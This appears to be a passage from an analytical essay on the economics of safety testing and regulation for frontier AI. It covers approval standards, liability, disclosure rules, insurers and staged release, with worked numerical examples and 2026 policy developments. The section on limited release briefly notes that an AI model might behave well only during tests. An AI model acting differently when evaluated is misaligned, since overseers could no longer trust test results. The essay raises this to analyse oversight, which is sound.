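A regulator can easily check a required amount of testing by counting tests. Whether the requirement helps depends on why the developer wasn't testing. In the two-outcome model, the developer that pays for only 90 of the 150 in damage still earns 10 on a harmful product, so an order to test doesn't change what it sells. The order works much better on a developer that would pay for all the harm but underestimates the risk, because that developer will act on the result.

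A fixed amount of testing also suits few products. Three clean reference distances are about right for a developer with no prior evidence, but too many if the evidence is strongly favourable and too few if it is worrying. And a developer required to run 1,000 tests can meet the requirement by choosing easy ones.

A minimum safety level instead bans harmful products and leaves the developer to find out whether its own product is harmful. Suppose the regulator audits products on sale and fines the makers of harmful ones. The developer that pays 90 would change its decision after a bad test result only if the expected fine exceeded 10. If the expected fine is 60, equal to the harm to outsiders, the developer wants to test when the risk is 10% or higher, as society would want.

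If audits catch only one harmful product in five, an expected fine of 60 requires an actual fine of 300, three times what the product earns. A company that can pay no more than 100 faces an expected fine of only 20, so it tests only if it estimates the risk at above 50%. Once fines reach the most a company can pay, the regulator has to improve its audits to raise the expected fine further. Catching three harmful products in five would bring it back to 60.

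### A fixed wait before release

A compulsory wait can encourage testing even if the regulator does nothing during it. In the earlier example of a rival about to launch, the test cost 5 and the delay took 15% of revenue, so a developer tested only if it estimated the risk at more than 31%. If the law makes every product wait at least as long as the test takes, the developer loses that time whether or not it tests. The lower limit for testing then falls to about 8%. If the wait also holds up the rival, the developer loses no customers and the limit is the ordinary 10%.

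A mandatory wait before release does not encourage tests that take longer than the wait, and it gives developers willing to sell a harmful product no reason to test. It also does little if the regulator is meant to evaluate the product in that time but lacks the staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the rule would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep pace with every frontier release. Keeping products off the market until the evaluator finished would solve that problem, but delays caused by understaffing would then be very expensive for developers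 and customers.

### Who applies for approval

An approval standard affects which products developers submit as well as which ones pass. Suppose applying costs $10 million, including the trials, approval is worth $1 billion, and an unsafe product passes 5% of the time. A developer that knows its product is unsafe can expect 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million, so it applies and makes $40 million on average. Applying pays whenever

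chance of passing × value of approval > cost of applying

so the regulator can deter this developer only with a pass rate for unsafe products below $10 million / $1 billion, or 1%.

Aleksey Tetenov worked out this idea in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016). He shows that a regulator can deter applicants who know their product is bad by setting the acceptable rate of false positives at the ratio of the trial's cost to the applicant's benefit from approval. He estimates this ratio at about 15% for an average late-stage drug trial. The 5% rate that statisticians often use by convention is therefore stricter than deterrence requires for an average drug, but too lenient for a product as lucrative as the one in the example.

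The regulator in the example has several ways to restore deterrence:

- **A stricter test.** A product exactly at the safety bar has a 5% chance of passing three clean tests and a 1% chance of passing 4.6. But a product with a tenth of that event rate also becomes less likely to pass, with its chance falling from 74% to 63%.
- **A higher price.** With a 5% pass rate, applying stops being profitable once it costs more than $50 million. This also keeps out small companies with safe products.
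- **Liability after approval.** If an unsafe product would later cost its maker $800 million in damages, approval is worth only $200 million to that maker. A 5% pass rate is then just low enough.

By the same formula, cheap automated evaluations can be a problem for AI regulation. If a full set costs a developer $100,000 and approval is worth $1 billion, unsafe models must pass less than 0.01% of the time for submitting them to be unprofitable. Few evaluations of AI models could show that the pass rate is that low, so a regulator would probably need to charge a substantial fee or impose penalties after release.

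Deterrence also works only on developers that know their product is unsafe. If unsafe products pass 1% of the time and safe ones 63%, a developer that thinks its product is 90% likely to be unsafe would put its chance of approval at 7.2%. That chance is worth $72 million, so the developer applies. If such developers' estimates are right, one in eight of their approved products will be unsafe. The regulator therefore still has to consider outside evidence about the product as well as the test result.

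### Developers that give up

Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2019) studies a developer that can keep gathering evidence until it persuades the regulator or gives up. The developer pays for the research, and the regulator bears losses from bad approvals. A stricter standard gives the regulator better evidence on the products submitted for approval, but it can make developers abandon good products sooner.

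An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer starts out 50% confident that its product is safe, and its confidence moves up or down gradually as results come in. Its chance of reaching the approval bar before giving up is

(starting confidence − confidence at which it gives up) / (approval bar − confidence at which it gives up)

| Approval bar | Developer gives up at | Safe products approved | Unsafe products approved |
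|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 76% | 4% |
| 99% | 20% | 75% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 35% | 46% | 0.5% |

Raising the confidence in safety required for approval from 95% to 99% barely reduces the share of safe products that get approved if developers are as persistent as before. If the extra testing makes them give up when their confidence falls to 35%, that share drops by 30 percentage points. The regulator can't judge a standard only by the products it sees, because it doesn't see the ones developers abandon during testing.

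Henry and Ottaviani find that letting the developer decide on release can even be best for society if research is expensive enough. This seems a poor argument for letting developers approve their own frontier AI models, because a few weeks of evaluation cost little compared with developing the model. The argument would have to rest on the losses from delay.

### Passing with a mixture

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) extends reasoning like Tetenov's to AI companies that can tailor what the regulator sees. In the paper's setup, a company pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which sets how much it may earn based on its test results. The regulator wants every company that breaks its requirement to expect to earn less than the fee from every licence, and every company that meets the requirement to expect to earn more than the fee from at least one.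 The regulator can observe the service but not the AI model's internal workings.

They prove that such a scheme exists only if the set of failing test-result distributions is closed and convex (a credal set). In practice, the important condition is convexity, which means that any random mixture of failing services must also fail.

Many reasonable rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a regulator requires an error rate below 10% for each of two groups of patients. One model makes errors for 16% of the first group and 2% of the second, and another does the reverse. Both models fail, but if a company sends each patient to one of the two at random, the error rate is 9% for both groups, and the company passes without improving either model.

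A regulator could close this loophole by also failing every mixture of failing services. In the example, it would then have to reject any company whose two error rates add up to 10% or more. That would exclude a company with a 6% error rate for each group, which comfortably meets the original requirement. Singh and colleagues point out that checklists are prone to this problem because a rule can work for each criterion separately and still fail when the regulator combines the criteria.

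The harm from the loophole depends on the type of danger. The patients in the example do get a 9% error rate, so one could argue that the company has complied. The loophole does more harm if one model helps with cyberattacks and the other with biological weapons, because a malicious user can repeat a request until it reaches the model that will help. A regulator with access to the company's systems could test each model separately, which is a good reason to ask for more than outside access.

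### Weak rules on the last company in the chain

Many AI products pass through two companies. A general-purpose developer builds an AI model, and a specialist adapts it for hospitals, banks or some other market. In a 2026 PNAS paper, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari use a theoretical model to show that regulating only the specialist can make the product less safe than having no rule, even though the specialist knows how customers will use it.

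In the model, the regulator first sets a minimum safety level for the general-purpose developer, the specialist, or both. The developer then invests in safety and performance, the specialist improves both, and the two companies share the revenue. The example below uses invented numbers and leaves out performance. Each point of final safety earns each company 8, and adding x points costs a company x².

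| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 | 48 | 48 |
| Specialist must reach 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 56 | 7 |
| Developer must reach 5, specialist 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 55 | 55 |

A minimum of 7 lowers the product's safety to 7 from the 8 it would reach without the rule. With the minimum in place, the developer knows the specialist will bring the product up to 7 even if the developer adds nothing. The developer therefore adds nothing, which saves it 16 in costs and loses it only 8 in revenue. The specialist stops once it has met the minimum, and it loses most of its profit.

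This happens only if the minimum is fairly close to the unregulated level. If the minimum is below 6 in the example, the developer would lose too much revenue by adding nothing, so the rule has no effect. A minimum above 8 raises safety even if it applies only to the specialist, but it leaves the specialist with very little profit.

When suitable rules apply to both companies, both earn more than they would without regulation, because each wants the other to invest more in safety and the rules assure each that the other will. This depends on customers paying for safety. If the danger falls on outsiders who pay nothing, making the public safer may still cost the companies money.

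### Paying private inspectors

Governments may lack the expertise to test frontier models themselves. One proposed solution is a regulatory market. The government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and each AI company must hire one to show that it meets the targets. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, ask how the government should pay these regulators. Good inspection tools and staff are expensive, and a flat fee gives a regulator no reason to pay for them.

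Paying regulators only for catching unsafe companies fails because companies can see how thorough their regulator is. Suppose thorough inspection costs a regulator 1 per company, and the government pays it 3 for each unsafe company it catches. If companies cut corners whatever the regulator does, and the regulator catches 60% of them, thorough inspection earns it a net 0.8 per company. But if companies behave safely when they face a thorough regulator, it catches none and loses 1 per company. The regulator then stops inspecting thoroughly, and the companies go back to cutting corners.

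Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time, unless the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With the same numbers, a thorough regulator whose companies are all safe earns 3 − 1 = 2. A careless one misses every violation and earns 3 only when the government fails to notice. Being thorough earns more as long as the government discovers more than a third of these misses. The government can't hand over all its testing to private companies, because it needs enough expertise to check their work.

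Inspection can change a race even if it misses some unsafe teams. In Han and colleagues' race model, with a 60% risk of disaster and a speed advantage of 1.5, two teams cut corners although both would earn more if they were safe. If inspectors stop every unsafe team they catch, a detection rate of about 24% is enough to make safety the more successful strategy. At a 35% risk, the detection rate must be about 44%, because a team gains more by skipping safety when the danger is lower. Bova and colleagues warn that inspection can also slow companies down where the risk is too small to justify it, and that nobody may know the true risk in time.

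### What the law requires in December 2026

Current rules for frontier AI rely much more on disclosure and the developer's own risk management than on outside approval.

| Instrument | Testing | Disclosure of testing | Wait before release | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required for models with systemic risk | To the authorities | None | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Detailed commitments, usually including outside evaluators | Report to the EU's AI Office | No fixed period | Voluntary |
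| California's SB 53 | No specified tests, but developers must follow their own framework | Public | None | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Public | None | From January 1, 2027 |
| US order of June 2026 | Government testing by agreement | None to the public | Up to 30 days, by agreement | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and outside audits | To a board committee | None | Voluntary |

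The EU AI Act has the strongest legal duty to test. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But providers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

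The code of practice describes how a company can meet these duties. Signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and the code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. OpenAI's safety staff reportedly had nine days for GPT-4o. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. The code leaves room for argument about what its commitments mean. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says the commitments are supposed to be interpreted in light of their purpose because AI develops so fast.

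California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law lets developers choose which tests to run and how much risk to accept. A company can therefore reduce its obligations by promising less in its framework, and having to publish can discourage it from running some tests. *Trust but Verify* argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

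The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A model that earns $1 billion a year brings in $1 million in about nine hours, so the fine by itself would hardly change a release date. Bad publicity or repeated violations could cost a company more. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $30 billion would be about $900 million.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a rule much closer to a minimum safety level. Federal law may limit what states can do. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

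The federal order of June 2026 is known as a 30-day safety review, but it covers only models selected for their hacking ability. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) selects them based on classified tests. A model that is dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not be covered. The review takes place before other trusted partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

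A voluntary scheme can still put pressure on developers. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, calls the order "voluntary in form" but says it creates a substantial system for reviewing models before release. Later that month, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 model only to selected partners at first, at the administration's request. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". This comes close to outside approval, but developers have no public standard to plan their tests around.

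The government kept the details of the scheme secret after completing it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met the August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose the contents, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished on September 10. The NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how demanding the tests are or whether a particular model has passed them.

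The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers a wider range of dangers but has no legal force. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also describes its terms partly as an instruction to self-police. The auditor can report that the controls are failing, but the accord gives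 no public body the power to stop a release.

### Proposals for a binding law

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had already called in June 2026 for the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

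1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, under a defined procedure.
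3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. One possibility is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle would replace self-approval with outside approval. Its effect would depend on details that matter in the models above, especially how often unsafe AI models pass and how the government pays and supervises private testers. The third principle would help with the loophole that Singh and colleagues found, since an evaluator inside the company can see which models the company actually runs.

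Testing before release can't prevent harm that a model does while the company is using it internally. Under Amodei's proposal, training and internal use could be blocked as well as release. According to Stanton, Anthropic has adopted some of the measures voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting the model do research on improving future ones, and has postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei argues that voluntary steps are not enough, because a single company that refuses to take part can put the public at risk.

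Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate on AI safety.

### Objections to approval before release

Delaying a release loses a larger share of a product's benefit when the product has a short useful life. In the two-outcome model, suppose the developer's earnings reflect the benefit to society and customers have no equally good alternative. If a product stays useful for two years, a 30-day review loses about 4% of its benefit. The review and a perfect test that costs 5 are then worthwhile for society when the risk is above about 17%. If a newer model replaces the product after six months, the review loses about 16%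 of the benefit, and the risk has to be above about 32%. These thresholds would be far lower if a harmful product could cause a catastrophe. Delay is therefore a good objection to reviewing every minor update, but a much weaker objection to reviewing models with new and dangerous abilities.

Requiring approval can also keep small companies out. If it costs $10 million to apply and a safe product has a 63% chance of passing, a company with a safe product that would earn $15 million if approved won't apply. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for exempting smaller companies that don't work at the frontier. Anthropic (2026) accordingly proposed a law with thresholds for revenue and spending, and a test of whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous. Such thresholds exempt most newcomers, but a small company can also be dangerous if it finds a cheap way to build a powerful model.

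Some critics distrust rules that a leading company helps to write. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects to giving Amodei so much influence while Anthropic is winning the race. *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that critics in the industry and the White House have called Anthropic's warnings a strategy for slowing its rivals. The suspicion is reasonable, since a leader gains if the rules slow its rivals. It is a reason to have independent officials set the standard, and equally a reason not to let the same companies approve their own products.

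One objection to approval rules is that American companies would wait while Chinese ones caught up. To address this, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports and remote access to data centres, and stronger protections against the theft or copying of models. An approval rule can also cover foreign companies that sell in the same market, as the EU AI Act does, but it is hard to enforce against a model that anyone can download from abroad.

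The objection applies more strongly to some of Amodei's principles than to others. A company can keep developing its next model while a regulator reviews the current one, so a 30-day review delays each release by 30 days, but the delays don't accumulate. They can accumulate under a limit on training or on using new models for research, because such a limit slows development itself. Foreign competition is therefore a much better argument against a national limit on the speed of development than against testing models before they go on sale.

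## When test results can be used against the developer

A developer is often the only one that can find out early that its product is dangerous, but it may have good reasons not to look. Test results stay in its files, where regulators, journalists and the lawyers of injured people may later read them. Avoiding information that is easy to get, because having it would make one worse off, is called strategic ignorance.

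A free test can hurt the developer if a court can read the result. It couldn't in the two-outcome model, because there the developer could always ignore the result. Suppose a harmful product still does 150 of damage, but the victims of an untested product can prove what injured them only 40% of the time. The developer then expects to pay 60 for a harmful product, so it still earns 40 by selling it. The victims could use a failed test as proof, which would raise the expected damages to the full 150, so the developer would have to drop the product and earn nothing. At a 30% risk, selling untested earns 82 on average, while running a free and perfect test first earns only 70, so the developer would pay up to 12 to avoid the test.

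### What customers make of silence

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) studies a similar problem with customers in place of courts. In its basic model, a company without direct competitors can pay to learn how much harm its product does to buyers, and isn't liable for that harm. Customers know how risky such products are on average but can't see whether the company has run a test. They pay less for a product they think is more dangerous.

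Under mandatory disclosure, the company must publish whatever it finds. Silence then means it ran no test, so customers assume an average risk. Under voluntary disclosure, the company publishes good results and hides bad ones. Customers know this, so they think worse of a product when its maker is silent, but only slightly worse, because the company may not have tested it.

Voluntary disclosure makes testing more valuable to the company. The company can keep quiet about a bad result, which limits the damage, and customers' suspicion of silence makes not testing more harmful to it. As a result, more companies test, but customers never see the bad results.

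Polinsky and Shavell give numerical examples in which either rule can lead to higher welfare, defined as the product's value to its buyers minus the harm and the cost of testing. Nine in ten customers value the product at 5, and the rest value it at 7. The product causes each buyer harm of either 4 or 6. A test costs 0.2 for half of the companies and 1 for the others.

| | 80% of products do the lesser harm | 25% of products do the lesser harm |
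|---|---|---|
| Companies that test under mandatory disclosure | Half | None |
| Companies that test under voluntary disclosure | Half | Half |
| Welfare per customer under mandatory disclosure | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Welfare per customer under voluntary disclosure | 0.70 | 0.16 |

When most products do the lesser harm, the same companies test under both rules, so mandatory disclosure is better. Under voluntary disclosure, many customers buy a product that is worth 5 to them but causes them 6 in harm.

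When most products do the greater harm, a test is worth 0.175 to a company that must publish the result and 0.218 to one that may stay silent. If a test costs 0.2, companies test only if they can hide a bad result. Some then discover that their product does the lesser harm, and more customers buy it. Hiding bad results does no damage in this case, because only people who value the product at 7 buy from a silent company, and they would buy it even if they knew the truth.

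This advantage of voluntary disclosure is small. By the same formulas, voluntary disclosure produces extra tests only in the narrow range where a test costs between 0.175 and 0.218. Mandatory disclosure seems better if companies would test anyway, but voluntary disclosure can be better if testing is barely profitable and most customers already avoid products they know little about.

Liability can remove the difference between the two rules. Under strict liability, the company compensates its customers for all harm, so customers don't care what the tests found. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took too little care, so a careful company has the same reasons to hide bad results as one that faces no liability.

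The model also assumes that the government can find out whether a company has tested, for example by questioning its staff under oath. If the government can't, companies can treat mandatory disclosure as voluntary.

### Immunity for ignorance

Wagner (1997) argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, punishes voluntary safety research. Victims must show with scientific evidence that a product probably caused their illness. For a cancer that appears decades after exposure, this usually takes studies that the manufacturer is best placed to run. A manufacturer that doesn't run them has what Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". One that does risks a "penalty for knowledge", because the results can help victims prove their case.

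Some courts don't hold manufacturers liable for dangers that only later science could reveal, as long as their research was "state of the art". Wagner considers this protection unreliable. Not every state offers it, and the victims' lawyers usually choose where to sue. If a jury decides that the research fell slightly short of that standard, the manufacturer loses the protection and its own bad results become evidence against it. New Jersey's highest court allowed the defence in a drug case in 1984 but refused it in an asbestos case two years later.

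In 1984, the US National Research Council found no toxicity information for about 80% of the roughly 48,500 largely unregulated chemicals on sale. The share was much lower for the ingredients of pesticides (38%) and drugs (25%), which manufacturers generally have to test before sale. Disclosure rules did little to fix this, since only about 17% of the notices manufacturers had to file for new chemicals contained any information on long-term effects.

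These figures are good evidence that companies rarely test for slow-acting harm unless the law requires it, but weaker evidence that fear of lawsuits is the reason. Wagner gives other reasons for not testing. A cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s, customers didn't reward it, and competitors that sold the same chemical could use the results for free. Wagner also accepts that the argument about lawsuits may not apply to injuries that appear immediately or to rare diseases with one known cause, because victims can trace those more easily.

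### DuPont's blood tests

Companies sometimes run tests and then hide the results. The chemical company DuPont used the compound PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. According to a memorandum from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2013), DuPont studied PFOA in pregnant workers and their babies in 1981 and obtained the first direct evidence that the chemical passes from mother to fetus in humans.

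The law required companies to report substantial risks immediately, but DuPont did not report this result. It also left the result out when the agency asked in 1997 for all known toxicological information on PFOA. The agency learned of it only in March 2001, from a lawyer who had obtained company documents in a lawsuit over polluted drinking water. The same documents indicated that DuPont had known since 1987 that PFOA in the water of nearby homes exceeded the company's own safety guideline.

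DuPont faced a maximum penalty of $183.8 million for not reporting the 1981 data for almost 20 years. It was ready to argue that the data merely confirmed animal results it had already submitted, and EPA worried that a judge might reduce the penalty to about $6 million. DuPont settled this and seven other charges for $16.5 million without admitting liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. EPA said in a news release that the fine was by far the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained.

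For two decades, then, DuPont could treat a mandatory disclosure rule as voluntary. Unfortunately, other companies could also conclude from the case that it is legally safer not to test. If DuPont had never tested its workers' blood, it would have had no result to report and would have faced no penalty on that charge.

A current case raises both problems. *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction* (Kerr, 2026) reports that lawyers for 29 US states accuse Meta, which owns Instagram, of covering up internal research that showed the app to be addictive for teenagers. According to court documents described in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, Meta also rebuffed internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. The cover-up is an allegation, and a company can turn down a study for innocent reasons. Still, of the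 studies proposed inside Meta, the states can use only those it ran.

### Recalls that invite lawsuits

Companies face a similar choice when deciding whether to recall a product. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, argues that fear of lawsuits can keep a harmful product on the market, because victims and juries treat a recall as an admission of fault.

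Suppose a company thinks one of its drugs is 80% likely to be harmful. Further sales would bring in 30, which is also what they are worth to patients. If the drug is harmful, it will cause 60 of the 100 in harm that future users suffer from illness. The expected harm from further sales is therefore 48, which is more than the 30 they are worth, so the company should recall the drug.

Past users have suffered as much as future users would. If the company keeps selling the drug, it expects to pay 96 for harm to both groups and lose 66 after revenue. If it recalls the drug, it avoids liability to future users, but in Ben-Shahar's model, every past user who fell ill then sues and wins, including those whose illness had another cause. The company expects to lose 80 from a recall, so it keeps selling.

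More research would be worthless to this company, because even if it knew for certain that the drug was harmful, it would lose 90 by selling and 100 by recalling. The problem gets worse the longer a product has been on sale. With these proportions, a company whose past sales are more than one and a half times its expected future sales would never recall the drug.

Recalls attract lawsuits. Ben-Shahar reports that Bayer faced no lawsuits over its cholesterol drug Baycol before withdrawing it in 2001, and close to 15,000 within a year afterwards. Merck faced thousands after withdrawing its painkiller Vioxx in 2004. These cases don't prove that the fear of lawsuits delays recalls.

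Ben-Shahar concludes that heavier liability would make the problem worse, and that courts should instead reduce a company's liability after a recall. One method is to stop lawyers from using the recall as evidence that the product was defective, as a federal rule of evidence already does for safety measures that follow an accident. A recall would still alert victims. Victims would also receive less compensation, although fewer people would suffer harm.

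The same fear can increase testing before release. A company that expects a recall to be very expensive has a reason to delay its launch and keep testing, possibly for longer than is good for the public. Liability after recalls can therefore cause too much testing before release and too little afterwards.

Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* studies harm that nobody can discover until some customers have suffered it. Lee finds that, under strict liability with ordinary compensation, the seller has an incentive to do too much secret testing, because if it finds a danger, it can quietly drop the product or try to fix it, which makes the public less likely to detect the harm. The seller also has an incentive to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result. Lee finds that courts could correct both incentives with punitive damages tailored to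 the circumstances, or more simply by granting immunity for unknowable harm.

Lee's seller can withdraw its product without telling everyone, but Ben-Shahar's company can't. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers is closer to Lee's seller, since it can often change the model without a public recall.

### Which liability rules encourage testing

We can compare these rules in the two-outcome model by assuming the developer uses the weaker test from earlier, which costs 5, misses half of all harmful products and passes every harmless one. That test is worth running for society when the risk is between 20% and 76%. Unless the table states otherwise, victims can prove what caused their injury 40% of the time, or always if the product failed the test.

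| Liability rule | Risk at which the developer tests |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, and victims can always prove the cause | 20% to 76% |
| Strict liability | Never |
| Developers that tested properly are not liable | Above 50% |
| The same, but courts honour the protection only half the time | Never |
| Developers that tested properly are not liable, and courts presume that an untested product caused the harm | Above 5% |
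| Compulsory insurance, with premiums equal to expected damages | Same as under the liability rule it covers |

Strict liability gives the right incentive only if victims can prove what harmed them and the developer can pay. Protecting developers that tested properly helps somewhat, but not if they doubt that courts will honour the protection.

In this example, negligence with a duty to test has the same effect as immunity for developers who tested well, because the developer pays damages only if it skipped the test. American courts already recognise a duty to test. In a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must test and inspect its product. Wagner points out that a manufacturer that skips the tests can still escape liability, because without them victims often can't prove that its product harmed them.

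Courts could solve this problem by presuming that an untested product caused the harm. Wagner notes that they sometimes shift the burden of proof in this way when the defendant controls the evidence. But the developer would then sell every product that passed, even if the prior risk was 90% and a product that passed still had an 82% chance of being harmful. It would also prefer the weakest test that earned the protection, since each fault a test found would prevent a sale. The value of immunity therefore depends on the testing standard that developers have to meet.

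### AI developers that must publish their results

California's SB 53 makes developers publish their test results but lets them choose which tests to run. This is close to the combination that reduces testing in Polinsky and Shavell's model. The EU requires developers to test frontier models, which makes it harder for them to avoid learning about dangers, but the requirement can't cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

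The model fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that the harm falls on customers. If an AI model might help somebody else build a weapon, a business that uses it to write software has little reason to pay less for it. The business might even pay more for a model that scores highly on hacking tests, since the same skill helps defenders find flaws. A developer is more likely to fear that a bad result will bring a government review, trigger its own promise not to release the model, or help someone sue it.

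Bad publicity alone would probably deter few tests. Suppose a developer that bears all the harm would lose 10 by publishing a bad result, even after dropping the product. It would run a perfect test when the risk is above 12.5%, instead of 10%. The effect is much larger when a test gives victims proof that they would otherwise lack. In the opening example, the developer refused even a free test.

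Ignorance therefore protects AI developers most against claims for slow and diffuse harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, where a victim would struggle to prove the cause. It protects them less when an AI agent breaks into a website, because the attack may leave records that lead back to the developer. Outsiders can also test many AI models soon after release, whereas studying whether a chemical causes cancer takes years. But outsiders can't easily test a model that a company uses only internally.

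OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra and held it back because it disliked the results, so fear of bad news didn't stop it from testing or acting. But GPT-4o's worrying persuasion result reportedly came after launch, and OpenAI blamed the test method. Neither case shows what OpenAI would have done under different disclosure rules, so the size of those rules' effect is unknown.

### Insurers that ask for tests

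An insurer can put pressure on a developer before anyone is hurt. Suppose a developer can pay only 90 of the 150 in damage, but the law requires insurance for the full amount and victims can always prove the cause. If the insurer charges 150 times the risk for an untested product and nothing for one that passes a perfect test, the developer will test when the risk is above 10%, as society would want. But if every developer pays the same premium, testing saves the developer nothing.

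*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers could make frontier AI companies more careful. Insurers can monitor a company, adjust its premium to its risk, or refuse cover unless it follows certain safety practices. But insurance can also make companies less careful, since the insurer pays for their accidents. Trout sees considerable potential for insurance to improve safety in frontier AI because the companies might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, are racing for customers and tend to have overconfident founders.

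Trout doesn't expect insurers to realise this potential without government intervention. He recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, ideally from a single specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the subject, though he states that the company didn't fund the research. His argument rests on economic theory and on experience in other industries, not on evidence that insurance has made AI developers test more.

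A test that reveals a danger can also cost insurers money, because they pay only what victims can prove. Trout cites critics who found that some insurers encouraged customers to avoid liability by hiding information. This supports Trout's case for concentrating on catastrophes, whose cause is more likely to be discovered whether or not the developer tested. For slow, diffuse harms, an insurer might be as willing as the developer to skip a test.

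## Testing through a limited release

Instead of running more laboratory tests or releasing a product to everyone, a developer can first release it to a restricted group and monitor what happens. This can reveal harms that laboratories rarely reproduce, such as those caused by how people use a product after months with it. It also makes it harder for an AI model to behave well only during tests, because the trial is real use. However, failures during a limited release affect real people, which the test-scheduling model represented as a penalty per event.

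### How many people have to be exposed

If a harm strikes each user independently with probability p, the chance that it strikes at least one of n users is

P(at least one case) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this formula to a harm that strikes one user in 10,000.

| Users | Chance of at least one case | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
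| 10 million | Almost 100% | 1,000 |

A trial with 1,000 users would probably miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000, but a trial with 30,000 would probably find it. On average, the larger trial would harm three people, compared with 1,000 if the developer released the product to ten million people at once.

Expanding the release in stages works even better. Suppose the developer releases the product to 1,000 people, then to 10,000 others, then to 100,000 others, and withdraws it after any stage in which anyone is harmed. On average, about four people are harmed, and the developer almost never misses the danger. A single trial with 30,000 people misses it 5% of the time, and the full release then harms about 1,000 people. Counting both the trial and the full release, this approach harms about 53 people on average.

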